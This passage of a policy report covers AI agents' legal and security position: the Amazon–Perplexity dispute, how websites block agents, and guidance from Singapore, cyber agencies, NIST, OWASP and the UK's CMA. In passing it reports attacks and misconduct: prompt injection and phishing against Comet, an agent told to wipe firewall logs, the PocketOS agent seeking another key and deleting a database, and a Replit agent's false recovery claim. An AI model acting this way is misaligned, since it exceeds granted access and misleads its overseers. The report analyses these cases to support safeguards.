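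Account closure is a more realistic threat, because a shop can do it without going to court. The customer could lose a paid membership and years of order history because of a feature in their browser. They may not know that the shop bans agents, since few people read a shop's terms and agent providers have little reason to point them out. In the flight case, an airline whose terms prohibited agents would also have another argument for refusing a refund.

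Providers benefit from the ruling without having to warn anyone. It would be fairer to require an agent to tell its user when a site prohibits agents, before the user risks losing their account.

### Security, choice and advertising

Amazon has real security concerns. Kaba's letter cites a report that one click on a malicious link could make Comet steal its user's data. It cites another in which Comet opened a phishing email, visited the fake site and asked its user for bank details. An agent inside a customer's account can see addresses and order history, and an attacker could misuse that access by planting an instruction for the agent. If the agent looks like Chrome, Amazon cannot easily tell a manipulated agent from a customer. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents.

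Amazon also says Comet gives its customers worse service. For example, the agent may miss the best price or delivery option, and it does not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. This is a weaker reason for a ban, because customers who dislike the results can stop using the agent.

Perplexity argues that people should be free to choose their own software, and that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon does have a motive to shut out agents, because its advertising business, which PPC Land values at $68.6 billion, depends on people looking at its pages. In the mock-store experiment by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, agents were less likely to pick products labelled "sponsored".

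Several civil liberties groups backed Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a joint brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations. They argued that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon. According to EFF, the judges wrote that the brief's explanation "articulates the nature of the system most clearly". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. The court also accepted part of the argument about choice, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

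Amazon's security argument is a stronger case for requiring agents to identify themselves than for banning them. If Comet identified itself, Amazon could watch its sessions more closely and contact Perplexity when something went wrong. But Amazon could also block every session, which gives Perplexity a reason not to identify Comet. Goldman writes that site owners need the power to keep out attackers but will claim more of it than they need. A duty to identify agents would probably work only if the law also limited when websites, or at least the largest marketplaces, could refuse them. The CFAA provides neither the duty nor the limit.

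### How sites block or admit agents

Amazon objected to Muse, Meta's personal agent, within two weeks of its launch and asked Meta to remove Amazon from it. Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, Muse users began seeing a pop-up stating that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials and scrapes account data. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage and cannot see them. Both descriptions of how Muse handles credentials could be accurate, since an agent can use a stored password without the model reading it. Constantin also reports that Amazon draws a comparison with food delivery apps, which Amazon says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

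Websites have several ways to turn agents away, and most work only if the agent cooperates.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A public file lists which programs should stay off which pages | Programs can ignore it, and the site needs a name to list |
| Filtering by user-agent string | The site refuses requests that carry certain labels | An agent can send an ordinary browser's label |
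| Detecting behaviour | The site looks for patterns that people rarely produce | It can block real customers, and providers can adapt |
| Terms of service | Customers agree not to use certain agents | The site still has to detect the agent and enforce the rule |
| Signed requests | The agent proves its identity with a secret key, as in the card networks' schemes | It identifies only agents that choose to sign |

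*Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon could not use robots.txt to ban Muse because Muse had no user-agent name to list. OpenAI's programs do have names, and in November 2025 Amazon used robots.txt to ban two of them, ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot, according to eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

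Other retailers have been more open to agents, often with conditions. Walmart agreed in October 2025 to sell through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which OpenAI later withdrew. In 2025, Shopify added a notice to its merchants' robots.txt files against agents that complete a payment without a final review step. Digiday reported that eBay had not blocked AI bots in its robots.txt file as of August 2025. Early in 2026, however, eBay changed its user agreement to ban "buy-for-me" agents that lack its permission. Frasers and lastminute.com accept agents that pay through Visa's programme.

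A block can also be temporary. If Meta changed Muse to get past Amazon's block, as Perplexity allegedly did with Comet, Amazon could build a new one or sue. After the August ruling, Amazon's anti-hacking claim would depend on where Muse's browser runs.

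## What does official guidance ask of those who deploy agents?

A company that deploys an agent can find plenty of official advice on doing so safely, most of it from 2026. Little of the advice is binding, and it covers preventing harm in much more detail than compensating for it.

### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Singapore launched a framework for organisations that deploy agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), addresses companies that buy agents as well as those that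 build them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

IMDA wants deployers to ask first whether a task suits an agent. An error does more damage if the agent can change data and nobody can undo the change. Errors are more likely if the agent plans its own steps, reads untrusted material or comes from a supplier that reveals little about how it works. For some tasks, ordinary software that follows fixed steps is better.

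If the deployer goes ahead, IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. For example, the deployer should make a forbidden tool unavailable instead of telling the agent not to use it. Each agent should have permissions that expire and its own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. Users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That last rule would not have prevented the outage at Amazon, because the engineer working with the Kiro agent already had unusually broad permissions.

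IMDA wants a person to approve irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments. It also wants deployers to monitor the approvers. If they almost never reject a request, or answer within seconds, they may be approving without reading. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, so this monitoring would probably flag them.

### The cybersecurity agencies' guidance

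About a week after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre [ASD's ACSC], 2026), joint guidance for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The two American agencies announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026) and 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance is not binding, and the agencies accept no liability for losses that result from relying on it.

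Their main advice, which is stricter than Singapore's, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should also consider whether simpler automation would be enough, or whether they could drop the task altogether.

In one of the agencies' examples, a company lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that might have revealed an attack. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

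The agencies also want an agent to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. At PocketOS, the agent ran into a credential problem and looked for another key. Under this advice, it would have reported the problem instead.

The agencies describe existing standards as immature and warn that gaps in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and tests improve.

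### NIST's identity project and the OWASP list

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an earlier stage. In February, the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a draft project on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may do. The paper is not a standard. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on questions such as how to audit agents, stop someone from later denying an agent's action, and limit prompt injection.

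The project would look at ways to trace each action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST wants to adapt existing login standards such as OAuth rather than invent new ones. Such tracing would help a company find out whose agent deleted a file, but it would help less in the flight case, where everyone knows who delegated the purchase and the dispute is about what the user asked for.

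In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of the ten main risks of agents. The list has no official force, although a NIST specialist sat on its review board. It matches most of the risks to real incidents, using EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, as an example of an outsider changing an agent's goal and Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse. Other entries cover poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents and polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions.

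OWASP's list of agent risks is a useful source of ideas for tests. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises one entry, identity and privilege abuse, as covering agents that reuse or escalate credentials. That closely fits the PocketOS deletion, which happened four months after the list was published. The "rogue agents" entry is less convincing. Its example is the agent that deleted Replit customer Jason Lemkin's data, but nothing public shows that this agent's false statement about recovery was more than an error.

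### The UK's consumer regulator

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026 for businesses whose agents deal with customers. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for its agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. It should also test the agent, have someone with suitable experience review its work regularly, and fix problems quickly.

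RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* explains that the guidance is not legally binding but shows what the CMA expects when it enforces consumer law. A business that breaks that law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate consumers.

In one of the CMA's examples, which is close to the flight case, a comparison service uses an agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest deals that match. If the agent keeps including deals that do not match, the business has to correct the problem quickly. An agent provider serving British users would be in a similar position if its agent kept booking non-refundable tickets for people who had asked for refundable ones, though a single wrong ticket is unlikely to interest the regulator.

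On the same day, the CMA published a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). It describes a hypothetical agent that manages a person's shopping and household finances, for example by switching their broadband provider. The suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions, strong audit logs and "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions".

Later that month, the CMA and the British regulators for finance, data protection and communications published a joint DRCF paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, to encourage debate. PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* points out that the paper sets no policy.

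### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding law, but it places few requirements on ordinary shopping or coding agents. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. An agent that books flights or corrects a shop's delivery charges is not high-risk, though it could become so if its deployer used it to rank job applicants.

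In 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk duties, which include human oversight, logs and reports of serious incidents. They were due to start that August, but will now start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts. The delay gives a company whose agent sorts job applications more time to comply, but doesn't affect the flight agent, which these duties never covered.

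The transparency rules matter more for ordinary agents. Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel already knows this, but the hotel clerk who receives its email may not, so an agent that contacts strangers should identify itself. Providers must also make AI-generated text and images detectable as such, with some exceptions. The Act has banned certain harmful forms of manipulation since February 2025, and it also addresses how well staff understand the AI they use.

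Model developers must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. An agent provider can use this information to choose a safer model, but the Act gives the user no right to compensation when that model makes a mistake.

### Comparing the advice

The table compares the three documents that give deployers detailed advice. NIST has so far mostly asked questions, and OWASP's list starts from risks.

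| Topic | Singapore | Cybersecurity agencies | UK CMA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Only the tools and data the task needs, enforced by software | The same, with credentials that expire when the job ends | No specific advice |
| Human approval | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | For actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse | Regular human checks of the agent's work |
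| Logging | Complete records that nobody can delete | Records of prompts, tool calls, decisions and actions | No specific advice, though the research paper suggests audit logs |
| Testing | Whole tasks, repeatedly, before and after release | Simulated attacks before release, and regular tests afterwards | Tests before release and checks afterwards |
| Incident reporting | Internal reports and a contact for users | A tested response plan and sharing of information about threats | Quick correction, but no duty to report |
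| User information | What the agent can do, how it uses data and whom to contact | Little for consumers | Disclosure if the use of AI might affect a decision |
| Division of responsibility | Clear roles inside the company and clear contracts with suppliers | A named owner for each risk | The business answers to its customers |

Singapore and the cybersecurity agencies agree on most technical points. Both want each agent to have limited access and its own identity, and both want agents to be introduced gradually. The CMA says little about access because its guidance covers how businesses treat customers, but a business could hardly monitor its agent as the CMA asks without keeping some record of what the agent did.

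### Where the advice conflicts

Official guidance conflicts most over which tasks to give an agent. The cybersecurity agencies' document restricts agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would exclude most shopping agents, since they handle addresses and payment details. The document also recommends that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, but such approval would be unnecessary if every deployer followed the restriction.

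IMDA instead includes case studies of agents doing sensitive work under tight controls. At Terminal 3, a company that sells privacy technology, an agent runs the monthly payroll. The head of human resources signs a limit on the total payment in advance, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the signed limits. The agent never sees salaries or bank details. IMDA's approach is more realistic for companies that can build such controls, but the agencies' restriction is a safer default for a small company that cannot. IMDA similarly advises keeping OpenClaw, the free personal agent, away from sensitive data and financial transactions.

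The documents also differ on how to correct an agent. The CMA repeatedly suggests refining its prompts and workflows, while IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit written only in a prompt. A clearer prompt may be enough for an agent that misreads a shop's returns policy, if someone checks the refunds, but it is a poor safeguard for an agent that can delete the order database.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend monitoring an agent's prompts, memory and internal reasoning as well as its actions. Spain's data protection authority warns that more logging can conflict with privacy. A deployer therefore has to decide how long to keep each kind of record, and the cybersecurity agencies do not specify a retention period.

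IMDA suggests that a business might ask users to double-check all the information its agent provides. This is reasonable for an employee who supervises a coding agent. It is less fair to a customer, who may have no better source, and a British business could not rely on such a notice to avoid responsibility. Air Canada lost a Canadian case on much the same point, having expected a customer to check its chatbot's answer against another page of its website.

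Some advice is hard to follow in today's market. For financial transactions, IMDA recommends standard commerce protocols where they apply, but most agent orders now go through shops' ordinary web pages.

### Who compensates whom?

None of these documents contains a general rule on who pays when an agent causes a loss. IMDA tells deployers to clarify each company's obligations in their contracts, and to reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps. A large bank can negotiate its contract, but a start-up that wants to use a coding agent usually has to accept the standard terms, with a low liability cap, or go without the agent.

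The cybersecurity agencies want organisations to define legal accountability in their policies. This helps a company decide which manager has to act after an incident, but an internal policy cannot make a supplier pay. The agencies understandably go no further, since they have no authority over contract or payment law.

The CMA comes closest to an answer, because it makes the business responsible to its customers and may be able to secure compensation for them. Its guidance does not cover whether the business can then recover the money from the agent provider or model developer. The liability safeguard in *Agentic AI and consumers* would favour the user in the flight case, because the agent acted outside clear instructions. But the safeguard is one line in an illustrative example, with no amount or procedure. Visa's rule instead makes the cardholder responsible for a registered provider's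 actions.

### A small shop lets an agent release code

The online shop in the earlier coding example had an agent fix its delivery charges. Suppose the shop has ten employees, two of them developers, and now wants the agent to release such fixes by itself.

The shop should first decide whether to let an agent make releases to live systems at all. Dayos, a company that sells business agents, faced a similar choice with its own IT requests, according to IMDA. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and other simple requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes every release to live systems.

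The shop could still let the agent release changes to page text and layout without approval, since a developer can reverse them within minutes. A developer would have to approve any change that affects prices or delivery charges, because reversing the code doesn't refund customers who have already paid too much. The agent would have no access to the customer database, payment settings or its own permissions.

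| | Decide | Record | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Which code and systems the agent's key covers | The key's permissions, owner and expiry date | Use the key to try to open the customer database |
| Approval | Which changes need a developer | Who approved each release and what they saw | Ask the agent to release a price change by itself |
| Outside material | Which packages, websites and connectors it may use | The approved list and versions | Plant a harmless instruction in a bug report |
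| Failure | Who can stop the agent, and when | Every tool call, in a log the agent cannot change | Reverse a release and restore a backup |
| Suppliers | How large a loss the shop can bear | Contract terms on security, logs and liability | Ask the provider for the full record of a trial task |

The shop should run each test of the agent several times, because the same request can lead to different actions, and repeat the tests when the agent provider changes the model. Step-by-step records make a failed test easier to understand. In a trial by Google and Singapore's government, an agent often put unnecessary personal details into applications for social assistance. The testers found in its recorded reasoning that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received. Such reasoning is useful evidence, but IMDA cautions that it may not accurately explain what the agent did.

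The shop might limit the number of approvals in the way that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, does. By default, Tencent's coding agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval for a command can be permanent within a project. This saves time, but an approval a developer gives in March may still apply in October, when the project contains something more valuable. The agent therefore asks again if a later command looks suspicious, and it explains complicated commands in plain language.

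Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without external connectors. During that phase, it prepared logging and other controls for the next one. The shop could likewise begin with one low-risk part of its website and let the agent do more only after reviewing several weeks of releases.

The shop could not follow all the advice. The cybersecurity agencies list more than 100 recommended practices, and IMDA's illustration divides the work among senior leaders, product teams, security specialists and users. The shop's two developers would fill most of these roles themselves. They could at least agree that whoever gives the agent a task does not approve the resulting release. They would also avoid the worst of what happened at PocketOS if they gave the agent a key with limited permissions and kept a backup in a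 separate account.

The shop would still be responsible to its customers. If the agent's change charged 400 people £3 more than the advertised delivery price, a British shop would have to deal with £1,200 in overcharges, whatever the agent provider had promised in its contract. The shop should therefore decide in advance how it would find and refund the affected orders.

### Enforcement so far

The most prominent official action so far concerns developers of agents rather than deployers. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the inquiry had begun that summer and the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other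 AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios.

An inquiry could affect deployers, since Anthropic has warned that it might have to change how it designs its models. However, an inquiry is not a finding that either company broke the law.

The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it does not need a law on agents. In 2025 it used this power against an AI product, finalising an order that required DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The FTC had alleged that the company never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. An agent provider that advertises guardrails it has not properly tested could face a similar complaint.

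There appears to be no public case yet of a regulator penalising a business for ignoring the 2026 guidance on agents. This is unsurprising for the voluntary documents, which cannot be enforced. The CMA could bring a case under ordinary consumer law, but its guidance is only nine months old.

### Does voluntary guidance come too late?

Critics can fairly object that companies release agents faster than public bodies write advice about them. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST's identity paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and that one of its authors was still due to present the next steps on 10 November. By that date, Meta's Muse had been on sale to the American public for two months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November.

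Singapore revised its framework within four months, which shows that official advice can move faster. The larger problem is that companies do not follow the advice that exists. The basic advice was available before the accidents. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposed in December 2023 that people approve high-stakes actions and always be able to shut an agent down, and the principle of least privilege is decades older.

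Small companies are the least likely to follow official guidance, because they have few people to read long documents and no one to check that they did. A safer default applies to them whether or not they read the guidance. When Railway began delaying all deletions, every customer gained some protection, even if they didn't know the guidance existed.

Voluntary advice may gradually gain legal force in other ways. Large customers can write it into their contracts, and a court deciding whether a company took ordinary care could look at what public agencies had recommended. The shop would then find it harder to defend giving its agent an unrestricted key. But with more than 100 recommended practices, a claimant could almost always find one that a small company had missed. Courts would therefore need to ask which practices a business of that size could reasonably have followed.
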